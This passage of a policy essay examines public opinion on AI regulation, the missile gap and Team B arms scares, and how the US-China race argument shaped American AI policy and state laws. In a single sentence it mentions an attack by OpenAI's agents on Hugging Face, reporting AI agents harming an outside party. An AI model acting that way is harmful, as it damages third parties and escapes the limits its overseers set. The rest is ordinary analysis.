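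People in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. In the two leading AI powers, Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views reflect their country's position in the competition. That is plausible, but the seven countries differ in too many other ways for the survey to establish it. Across the whole sample, the preference for international rules was strongest for military AI, where an agreement between rivals would matter a great deal.

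Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, meaning people with a good education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. Similarly, in Pew's American survey, half of graduates thought it extremely or very important to lead in AI, compared with 39 percent of people without a degree. Most senior officials come from this part of society, so some of the difference between leaders and the public may exist before anyone takes office.

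The study included 2,036 people in China, who strongly supported regulating AI and preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms. They also leaned towards safety over innovation, but if they had no preference, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. This result does not show that the Chinese public clearly puts safety first, or that it does not care about safety.

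Surveys in China are hard to interpret, and a larger sample would not fix the main problems. Respondents may worry about who will see their answers, and choosing government authority over private firms is a safe answer in a one-party state. State media also strongly influence what people hear about American intentions. If most respondents wanted China to race, their answers might reflect the official message, in which case they would not show that the leadership was following public demand. Online samples such as Myrick and Wang's also represent the Chinese population poorly.

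A list experiment can reduce respondents' fear of giving a wrong answer. Half of them see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China should accept limits on its most advanced AI." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the first half agree with 2.0 on average and the second half with 2.3, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view of it. This method would reduce self-censorship, but not the influence of state media. A conjoint experiment offers a little of the same protection, since a choice between two packages does not show which feature decided it.

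### Why AI has not divided the parties more

American voters of both parties mostly want rules for AI, and politicians have had trouble making it a partisan issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They studied the effect of AI and automation on jobs, not the competition with China.

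Some people read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI by a fictional politician, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements changed opinions mainly by weakening people's existing beliefs. Pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic statement, and optimists became more worried after the pessimistic one.

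The researchers also asked people whether they would sign a real online petition that was for AI, against it or balanced. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share willing to sign any petition by about three percentage points, and the pessimistic one had no clear effect. Among those willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements moved support towards the balanced petition. A party that wants to excite its supporters and set them against its opponents would gain little from such results. Battiston and colleagues argue that this and uncertainty about who will win and lose from AI give politicians reason to wait.

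This explanation may not carry over to China. The imaginary politician had no party, so respondents had no partisan reason to accept or reject the message. In Myrick's 2019 experiment, a warning about China from Trump did push the parties apart. Unlike job losses from software, a foreign rival also gives politicians an opponent to blame. Even on job losses, a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later found no lasting change in which policies they wanted.

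Voters do not clearly prefer either American party on AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51 percent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In an NBC News poll from around the start of March, voters did not trust either party to deal with AI adequately (Washington Times 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the share was much larger among Democrats (77 percent) than Republicans (53 percent).

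### Opinions that few people vote on

Polls that ask only about AI make it seem more important to voters than it is when they weigh it against other issues. In another Fox News poll, 77 percent of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, by Harbath and published by the Rainey Center, reports that 81 percent thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Yet when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their two most important issues in May and June 2026, only 6 percent named AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, adds that 27 percent of the same voters thought AI was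 likely to cause human extinction, which suggests that an appeal to survival may not affect how people vote even when they believe it.

Leaders care about how many people on each side would change their vote over an issue. Suppose two-thirds of voters favour restraint in AI and one-third oppose it. If 3 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents would vote on the issue, restraint would win the leader 2 percent of the electorate and lose them 4 percent. The leader would lose votes on balance by choosing the more popular policy. None of the polls on AI measured this difference in intensity, so they don't provide a value for the domestic penalty in the game models.

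In the Reagan Institute's survey, a third of respondents said the Trump administration had not been tough enough on China, while 12 percent said it had been too tough. This imbalance suggests that opponents have a reason to attack a president for softness, as outbidding requires. But 44 percent thought the policy was about right, and some Democrats may have called Trump weak because they dislike him, not because they want a harder policy.

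AI is a low priority for most American voters, which probably gives leaders a good deal of freedom on it. Most voters would tolerate either a race or safety rules that slowed it down, so public opinion does not force a president into either. Voters' lack of interest also leaves more influence to organised groups that do care, including AI companies that spend money in elections. Present opinion is a poor guide to what would happen after a frightening event, such as an AI accident or a sudden Chinese advance, because many people who now give AI little thought might begin to vote on it.

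## Historical evidence on weak institutions and arms scares

History offers some evidence of how leaders behave when a rival seems about to overtake them, which surveys cannot show. Statistical studies compare how often countries with different institutions have gone to war. Two American arms scares, over Soviet missiles in the late 1950s and Soviet aims in 1976, show in more detail how claims about a rival affected what a government built.

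### Half-built democracies

Mansfield and Snyder, in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, tested an early version of the theory they later developed in *Electing to Fight*. They recorded whether each independent state entered a war with a foreign opponent, including colonial wars, in each year from 1816 to 1992. They classified regimes using a database that scores them from −10 to 10, counting states above 6 as democracies, those below −6 as autocracies and the rest as mixed. They defined an incomplete democratic transition as a change from autocracy to a mixed regime within five years.

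Mansfield and Snyder measured institutions with an index, *D*, from 0 to 10. It rises when clear rules govern who may compete for power and when the central government holds more of the authority. The average is 5.6. In their main model, an incomplete transition multiplies the odds of entering a war by e^(2.683 − 0.515*D*). This multiplier is about 5 when *D* is 2 and falls to 1, meaning no effect, when *D* is about 5.2. The table gives the chance of entering a war in a given year for a state that is not a major power and has no civil war. The middle column contains their figures, and the last is calculated from their coefficients.

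| Institutional index, *D* | After an incomplete transition | With no change of regime |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 2.4% |

The extra danger therefore exists only where institutions are weaker than average. Transitions that ended in full democracy showed no consistent link with war.

Chile in 1879 fits the theory well. It had recently extended the vote to all male property owners, and its index was only 3. President Aníbal Pinto wanted to avoid war with Bolivia and Peru, but an election was coming and the opposition called his foreign policy cowardly. Mining companies with interests in the disputed desert also planted pro-war stories in the press. Pinto declared war to stay in office. In Germany before 1914, the government claimed that enemies encircled the country, and middle-class nationalists replied that it was therefore doing far too little.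 The government tried to outdo them by provoking crises with France over Morocco, which drew Germany's opponents closer together.

Mansfield and Snyder also checked who started the wars, because democratising states might just be easy targets. States that had made incomplete transitions were more likely to start them, but this was clear only when the researchers measured the transition over seven years or more. The strength of institutions made no detectable difference to who started wars. This finding fits poorly with the theory that weak institutions allow leaders to stir up nationalism and attack.

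Narang and Nelson (2009) raise a more damaging objection in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers*. They found very few cases in which a state with weak institutions went to war after an incomplete transition, and the statistical relationship depends entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War. Several new or changing states fought over the collapsing empire within a few years, so a model that treats these wars as independent will overstate the strength of the evidence. Mansfield and Snyder's own case studies add little support, because they chose only two, and one of them, Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, followed a complete transition to democracy.

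*Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (Mansfield and Snyder, 2009) defended the theory in the same issue of the journal. Germany and Chile show that incomplete transitions to democracy can push governments towards war in the way Mansfield and Snyder describe, but the statistics are much weaker evidence that this happens regularly.

### Which autocrats start conflicts

Autocracies also differ in how far anyone can restrain the leader. Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), argues that in some dictatorships, insiders can punish a leader for a foolish foreign policy. Which policies they will punish depends on whether they are civilian party officials, who tend to be sceptical of using force, or military officers, who are readier to use it. In a personalist regime, where one person controls appointments and the security services, nobody can reliably restrain or punish the leader.

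Autocracies can be divided into four types. A civilian leader may answer to a party elite, like Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964, or dominate the party, like Joseph Stalin. A military leader may likewise answer to fellow officers or dominate them. Weeks compared how often these regimes started militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars, in the decades after 1945. Civilian regimes with a powerful elite started disputes no more often than democracies did, while the other three types started them more often.

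The study suggests that elections are not the only effective check on a leader. But personalist leaders often reach power through violence, and a person willing to take that risk may also take risks abroad. Some of their belligerence may therefore reflect the kind of person who becomes a dictator rather than the lack of restraint once in power.

### What follows for a democracy with weakening checks

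Weeks's argument links aggression to leaders whom nobody can punish. This gives some support to the idea that the United States would become more aggressive towards China if Congress, the courts and the press lost power over the president. But an American president would still face elections, and Weeks's study did not examine how democracies change as their checks weaken.

Mansfield and Snyder's results are even harder to apply. Their index counts few constraints on the chief executive as a sign of strong institutions, because they wanted to measure a government's ability to manage competing groups. A president who escaped congressional control would therefore raise the score. In this sense, "weak institutions" in their study means almost the opposite of institutions too weak to check a leader's claims.

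They also looked at states that slipped from democracy to a mixed regime. One of their four main tests gave some evidence that these states entered more wars when authority was less concentrated, but the other three did not. When they measured regime change over periods of up to eight years, none of these states started a war with another country. This is mildly reassuring, but there were few cases, and a democracy can lose important checks and still be classified as a democracy.

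These studies also measure wars and military disputes, but a government can race to build a dangerous technology without threatening anyone. Even a strong link between weak checks and war would therefore not show that weak checks produce arms races. The two American scares are more useful on this question, although they occurred in a democracy with fairly strong institutions.

### The missile gap

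In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon able to reach the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched the Sputnik satellite. In November the Gaither committee, which President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed to study civil defence, warned him that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise attack. Its secret report leaked to the *Washington Post* before the end of the year.

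American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. Their forecasts for 1961 fell repeatedly.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs expected by about mid-1961 |
|---|---:|
| August 1958 | up to 500, in 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |
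| Actual number ready for use | about 4 |

The first figure was an estimate of what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority. But the first Soviet ICBM was so large and slow to prepare that Khrushchev decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a better one. He hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes photographed no ICBM bases, but they covered only part of the country, and their flights over the country ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

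Democrats used the higher estimates against Eisenhower. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, accused the administration of understating the danger. One of his sources was a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted in 1958 that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs and the United States 70. John F. Kennedy raised the missile gap in a Senate speech that year and again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not explain why without revealing the U-2 flights.

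The first successful American spy satellite returned film in August 1960, and later flights photographed the places where analysts expected to find missile bases. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate to 10–25 because of this evidence. The new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already told reporters in February that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour, and the White House had quickly distanced itself from his remark.

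Even so, the United States built far more missiles than Eisenhower had planned. His last programme provided for several hundred land-based Minuteman missiles and 19 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. In March 1961 Kennedy asked for ten more submarines and doubled the capacity for producing Minutemen. The United States eventually built 41 Polaris submarines and deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

Most of the early error seems honest. Analysts had little evidence about a closed country, a surprise attack would have been catastrophic, and Khrushchev was trying to mislead them. The Air Force is harder to judge, because it gave the highest estimates and would operate most of the new missiles. The Army and Navy, in turn, had reason to resist a larger Air Force budget. Officers in each service may still have believed their own figures. Kennedy probably believed in the gap during the campaign. In July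 1960 he asked Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Pentagon. The clearest case of threat inflation came from Khrushchev, who knowingly exaggerated his own country's strength.

Honest error cannot explain why the programme kept growing after September 1961. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), David Halberstam describes White House advisers arguing that 450 Minuteman missiles would do as well as 950. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Halberstam's account is second-hand, but it describes the kind of domestic penalty that the game models subtract from a leader's payoff for restraint.

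Without the domestic contest, the United States would probably still have built Polaris and Minuteman, since the Soviet Union could build ICBMs and both programmes began under Eisenhower, but it might well have built several hundred fewer missiles. The larger force also did harm beyond its expense. Once American officials announced in October 1961 that the United States was far ahead, Khrushchev had more reason to look for a cheap way to catch up, which was probably one of his motives for putting missiles in Cuba the next year.

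### Team B

By the mid-1970s, satellites had made it much easier to count Soviet missiles, so American arguments turned to how good the weapons were and what Soviet leaders meant to do with them. In 1974, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated Soviet missile deployments. He had a point about the 1960s, when analysts switched from overestimating future Soviet missile numbers to underestimating them.

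A board of outside advisers to the president wanted independent experts to challenge the CIA. William Colby, the agency's director, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. That year, Ronald Reagan was competing with President Gerald Ford for the Republican nomination and attacking détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, and Ford stopped using the word.

The CIA's analysts became Team A. Team B consisted of three panels with access to the same secret evidence. One studied Soviet air defences and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became famous. Its members included Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report nearly twenty years earlier. The organisers chose people known to take a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA did.

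Pipes's panel argued that CIA analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. It believed Moscow wanted forces that could fight and win a nuclear war, not just deter an attack. The panel had reason to question the CIA's assumption, because Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight such a war. But it treated military preparations as strong evidence of intent, even though generals prepare for many wars that their leaders hope to avoid.

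Several of its specific claims held up poorly. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. It also found no sign that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound. The panel thought this absence hard to understand and suggested that they might have secretly deployed a system that could. This reasoning treats both evidence and a lack of evidence as confirming a threat, similar to the circular argument that Kaufmann identified in the debate before the Iraq war.

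Team A did not do especially well either. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet spending on new weapons had hardly grown since 1976, the year Team B warned of a relentless build-up. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that, in estimates from 1974 to 1986, the agencies had consistently overestimated how fast Soviet forces would modernise. A fair contest between analysts might have exposed that error, but Team B could not, because it argued only for higher estimates of the threat. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel on objectives for representing only one part of expert opinion.

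There is little evidence that Pipes and his colleagues knowingly exaggerated. Most had held the same views for years and continued to defend them, so their estimate looks more like threat emphasis than threat inflation. But a panel chosen from people who all lean the same way can produce a distorted estimate even if every member is sincere.

Team B's effect on policy is hard to isolate. The official estimate at the end of 1976 was gloomier than earlier ones, but Bush denied that Team B was the cause. Its conclusions leaked to the press before Jimmy Carter took office in January 1977. Nitze and Pipes also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group founded in late 1976 that campaigned against the SALT II treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Reagan joined the committee and later gave many of its members jobs in his administration. The Senate never approved the treaty, although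 the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 did more immediate damage to its chances than the committee's campaign did.

Team B was not responsible for most of the weapons that followed. Work on the MX missile, the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber had begun before 1976, and the Soviet Union was deploying large missiles with several warheads each. Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977 despite Team B's warnings. Reagan revived it and bought 100, but he deployed only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that Carter had planned. Domestic politics probably affected the speed of the build-up and the fate of the treaty more than which weapons the United States built.

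### Why a shared danger did not produce control

Macrosecuritisation means presenting a danger as a threat to all of humanity. The atomic bomb seems ideally suited to this, since both superpowers said after 1945 that it threatened civilisation. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), Rendall treats the bomb as a warning about how states adopt a technology that endangers human existence and then become locked into it. Rendall argues that relying on nuclear weapons will lead to catastrophe in the long run, but that states value them because they seem to make wars less frequent in the short run.

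A leader might accept such a bargain because they can reasonably expect to benefit, while the danger accumulates for those who come later. Suppose nuclear deterrence prevents most large wars but carries a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. A president who serves eight years has a 92 percent chance of leaving office without a nuclear war, but the chance of getting through a century without one is only 37 percent.

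Governments tried to control the bomb before this reliance took hold. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and settle inspections later. Each side therefore asked the other to take the greater risk at the start. In terms of the game models, neither side trusted the other enough to choose joint restraint, even though both agreed it was the best outcome.

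Domestic politics made the American offer less flexible. Senators had objected to sharing atomic secrets before safeguards were in place, and President Truman chose Baruch partly because Congress trusted him. But a more generous plan would probably have failed too. Stalin was already building his own bomb, and he was unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the Soviet Union. The structural realists seem to have the better explanation in this case.

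Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, puts more of the blame on the international order that developed afterwards. He argues that nuclear war is an objective threat to human existence and that the liberal international order has prioritized preserving itself and the nuclear order over removing that threat. On this view, arms control can manage the weapons for decades without removing the underlying danger.

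States could find AI harder to give up than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are useful mainly for deterring other states, but companies and consumers use AI every day, so many more people would lose something if governments restricted it. But a limit on the most dangerous systems would not have to cover most of these uses, and states do not yet depend on superintelligence for their security. If the history of nuclear weapons is a guide, states would find it easier to agree on limits before they come to depend on it.

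### What carries over to AI

The missile gap began when analysts treated what the Soviet Union could build as a forecast of what it would build. Americans could make the same mistake about China. Chinese developers may be able to use most of their chips to race toward superintelligence, but the Brookings analysis suggests they may be pursuing other kinds of progress. Both situations give cautious people a reason to prepare for the worst, and a politician can easily present the worst case as the likely one.

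AI capability is much harder to measure than missile numbers. In 1961 the agencies agreed on what they were counting, and photographs of a few sites could refute an estimate of hundreds. Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors might count the chips inside, but neither would reveal what a model can do or how efficiently its developers use the chips. Measures of the American lead already differ, so politicians can choose the one that suits them. An AI scare might therefore last longer than the missile gap. It might look more like the Team B dispute, in which people agreed on most of the numbers but not on what they meant.

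Secrecy also works differently with AI. Eisenhower had evidence against the missile gap but could not publish it without exposing his source. Private companies hold much of the information about the most advanced AI systems, and a government may have to rely on what they choose to reveal. Like Convair, these companies have a financial interest in how officials see the threat, but their interests conflict more, so one company may have reason to contradict another. Outsiders can also test the models that Chinese developers publish, which nobody could do with a Soviet missile.

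A competing review could still help expose errors in official estimates of Chinese AI, if its organisers chose experts who disagreed with each other as well as with the government. They would have trouble finding enough independent experts, because many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for companies with a stake in the answer.

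## The race argument in American AI policy

American companies, officials and researchers have been making race arguments about China since 2017. Examples are easy to find, but it is much harder to tell what these arguments changed, because politicians usually had other reasons for the decisions they made.

### Who makes the argument

Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made some of the earliest counts of passages describing AI as a contest between countries or companies. For *Mainframes*, they searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019, and judged the purpose of each such passage. Most simply explained the state of the world. The Americans who most often used the idea to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense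 Department.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Between 2012 and 2020, 125,567 of these articles mentioned AI. The competition frame was used 1,702 times, compared with 688 for the idea that AI will replace workers, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots, but more than 97 percent of the articles on AI used none of the four. The competition frame's share of AI coverage peaked in 2015, so later growth in its use came mostly from the growth of AI coverage as a whole.

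These numbers are a poor measure of the race argument about China. The search looked for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so an article about two companies competing for customers could count. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses, more than any other source. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for 30 percent.

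Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim (2026) look instead at who used the argument between 2017 and 2025 and what they wanted. Liu describes this work in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer), which draws on advertisements, congressional testimony, companies' submissions to the government, and the careers and investments of the people involved. It begins with China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

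Defence suppliers used the argument to ask for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI and the software company Palantir won large contracts.

Under President Biden, a different group used the argument to justify keeping chips from China. The group included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired a national commission on AI, and researchers who expected AGI soon and thought the first country to build it might dominate the others. Amodei and Aschenbrenner made similar cases in widely read essays in 2024. Aschenbrenner then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

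When Trump returned to office, companies and investors close to the White House used the same premise to argue for weaker regulation and more exports. OpenAI's advice on the administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. China came up in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

People have used the race argument to support both chip controls and chip sales, so some of them probably chose the policy first. But people who sincerely feared China could also disagree about what to do. The examples do not show how often companies relied on other arguments, or how often an appeal to China failed. Liu also discloses a conflict of interest. Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded organisations that helped shape Biden's chip policy and has close links with Anthropic.

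Other researchers support the claim that the industry uses the race argument unusually consistently. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, examined a 300,000-word sample of how people in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States talk about AI. Industry speakers repeatedly described AI as a race, while academics and campaigners used many images without settling on one. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* describes companies and national security groups using the argument against antitrust and privacy rules as well as AI regulation.

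In earlier work that Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that actors associated with the United States are almost entirely responsible for the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. China could still have ambitions in AI, since a country can want better industrial robots and weapons without trying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that China might start such a race if it came to believe the American story.

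### Deregulation and racial fear

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win in AI the "Regulation Sacrifice". If several countries act on this belief, they face another prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the rules is the cooperative choice. Each country drops safeguards to keep up with the others, and all of them become less safe.

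Abiri argues that sacrificing safeguards for speed makes sense only if the lead it gains will last, regulation slows innovation a great deal, and the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards. He doubts all three. On one measure, the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also cites research finding that environmental rules do little harm to competitiveness and sometimes encourage innovation. If models spread quickly, deregulation may also give terrorists and hostile states dangerous tools without giving the United States a lasting advantage.

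His point about short leads is persuasive for ordinary commercial AI, but it is weaker against someone who expects an intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive. The environmental research is also only loosely relevant, since a car maker can comply with a rule by selling cleaner cars, while a rule on advanced models might stop a release.

Abiri's evidence is mostly what politicians and companies say, so it does not establish that countries are deregulating in response to each other. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China. But Democrats often argue that good safeguards would help America lead, so wanting to win does not always lead to deregulation. Abiri's main Chinese example is the country's 2023 rules for generative AI. Regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from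 these rules but kept security assessments and political censorship, and they may have relaxed the rules for economic growth rather than to match the United States.

McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, argues that American talk of an AI arms race also repeats older racial fears. In a close reading of news articles gathered through daily searches in 2022 and 2023, she found that many presented the contest as a clash between civilisations that could never cooperate. She compares this with American anxiety about Japanese industry in the 1980s, and warns that hostility to a foreign government can become suspicion of people at home. In 1982 two Detroit men killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, at a time of anger over Japanese cars. Between 2018 and 2022, the Justice Department's China Initiative looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions.

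McInerney selected the articles by their headlines and did not count how many used racial language, so her study cannot show how common it is. But she does identify a way such language could make agreements harder. Anyone who thinks the Chinese are untrustworthy by nature will think Beijing is unlikely to keep a promise, whatever it does.

### The case that the threat is real

Bill Drexel makes one of the fullest cases for competing hard with China in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He thinks AI will change warfare, governments' power over their citizens, genetic engineering, and the risk of catastrophic accidents. The United States and China would both benefit from agreeing on standards in these areas, but he thinks agreement is unlikely because China is too reluctant to cooperate. He rates the prospects as negligible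 for state surveillance, low for warfare and genetics, and only a little better for catastrophic risks.

Drexel thinks near-equality with China is dangerous. If neither country were clearly ahead and they could not agree on limits, he expects both would lower their standards to gain an advantage. A large American lead would give the United States more power to set the standards. He also thinks China has a poor safety culture despite its regulations, and that countries would therefore be safer adopting American systems than Chinese ones. He acknowledges that a race may make AI less safe, but thinks it has already begun and sees no better option.

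Drexel makes more than a lobbyist's argument, since he criticises American companies for helping authoritarian governments use technology to control people. He also wants Washington to keep talking to Beijing about military AI and, discreetly, about safety. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) adds that the competition will help determine the ethical character of AI. Anthropic, a company with its own stake in the matter, makes a related case in *2028* (2026), where it warns that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for repression on an unprecedented scale.

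Many members of Congress share these concerns. Representative Gary Palmer, a Republican, told a 2025 hearing that the United States was in an AI arms race with China. In April 2026 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on Chinese efforts to steal American AI technology. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen 2026) reports that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called chip smuggling a "pervasive threat". Investigators can test that claim by tracing shipments and bringing prosecutions, but a claim that China is about to "win" is much harder to test.

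Critics who show that companies profit from the race argument have not shown that it is false. China's surveillance systems and military AI can threaten other people even if China is not pursuing AGI. But Drexel's conclusion depends on American developers staying careful while they try to extend their lead, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they will. A much larger American lead could also make Beijing compete harder, as the security dilemma implies.

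People who take the rivalry seriously disagree about how much of American policy it explains. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, a speaker named Edelman says that some people on both sides see a race, but he doubts that it drives most of that policy. He thinks Americans rely on the idea too much because it is simple.

### What the argument changed

The race argument changed a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Private records could show this, but few have been released. For now, the best clues are whether officials made the argument before they decided, whether they had other strong motives, and whether their opponents were also making it.

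| Decision | Race claim | Other explanations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, November 2024 | The United States must get AGI first | The commission's job is to look for dangers from China | No such programme from Congress |
| Repeal of Biden's AI order, January 2025 | DeepSeek showed that the race was close | Trump had already promised to repeal it | Repeal on his first day |
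| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The United States must achieve global dominance | Dislike of regulation, business interests | Official policy |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State laws would help China win | Companies wanted a single set of rules | Defeat in the Senate |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 | Regulation would slow American companies | Concern about safety and consumers | Laws passed |
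| Sales of H200 chips to China, December 2025 | Both sides claimed their policy would beat China | Nvidia's profits, government revenue, trade talks | Sales allowed |
| Order on AI oversight, May 2026 | Oversight could cost the United States its lead | Worries about investment and jobs | Postponed, then issued in early June |
| Refusal of a slowdown, September 2026 | The United States must stay ahead | Dislike of regulation, the AI boom | No pause ordered by the government |
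| White House accord, September 2026 | Binding rules would slow American companies | Public concern, companies' own calls for caution | Voluntary commitments |

One member of the commission, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later joined Trump's State Department. But the commission's proposal had little direct effect, and Congress did not set up a programme to acquire AGI. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to build an AI platform for science and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project, but the platform was meant for research in fields such as energy and medicine. The government had less reason to pay for a race to AGI because private companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

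DeepSeek's R1 model gave Trump's officials a better argument for repealing Biden's AI order, but Trump had decided to repeal it before the model came out. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump promised during his campaign to repeal it, and he did so on the day he took office, the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, later said the model proved that Trump had been right to repeal the order.

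The motives behind the AI Action Plan are harder to separate, because the race was its official justification. The administration called it *Winning the Race*, and International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio calling victory "non-negotiable". The plan proposed removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government. Trump favoured less regulation in most industries, and several of his advisers had worked for or invested in companies that would benefit. He would probably have adopted much of the plan without a Chinese rival, although he might have found it harder to justify the large government role in exports and military AI.

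Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a race argument made for an American audience can weaken supporters of restraint in China.

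### State laws

The race argument had a mixed record in the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of powerful models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. The next year he signed a weaker law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

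In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said that without the ban the United States would lose to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) links talk of an AI cold war to securitisation, which needs a willing audience. Senators were not willing to accept the argument for the ban, although many wanted to beat China. Some cared more about protecting children and musicians from AI, or about the right of states to make their own laws.

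In December 2025 Trump tried again, signing an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The order again cited a race with adversaries. But a president cannot repeal a state law, and within days New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting rules for developers of advanced models from January 2027. Illinois had already restricted the use of AI in psychotherapy. Industry pressure may still have influenced the content of these laws, since California's law is much weaker than SB 1047 and New York's governor narrowed her state's bill before signing it.

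### Chips for China

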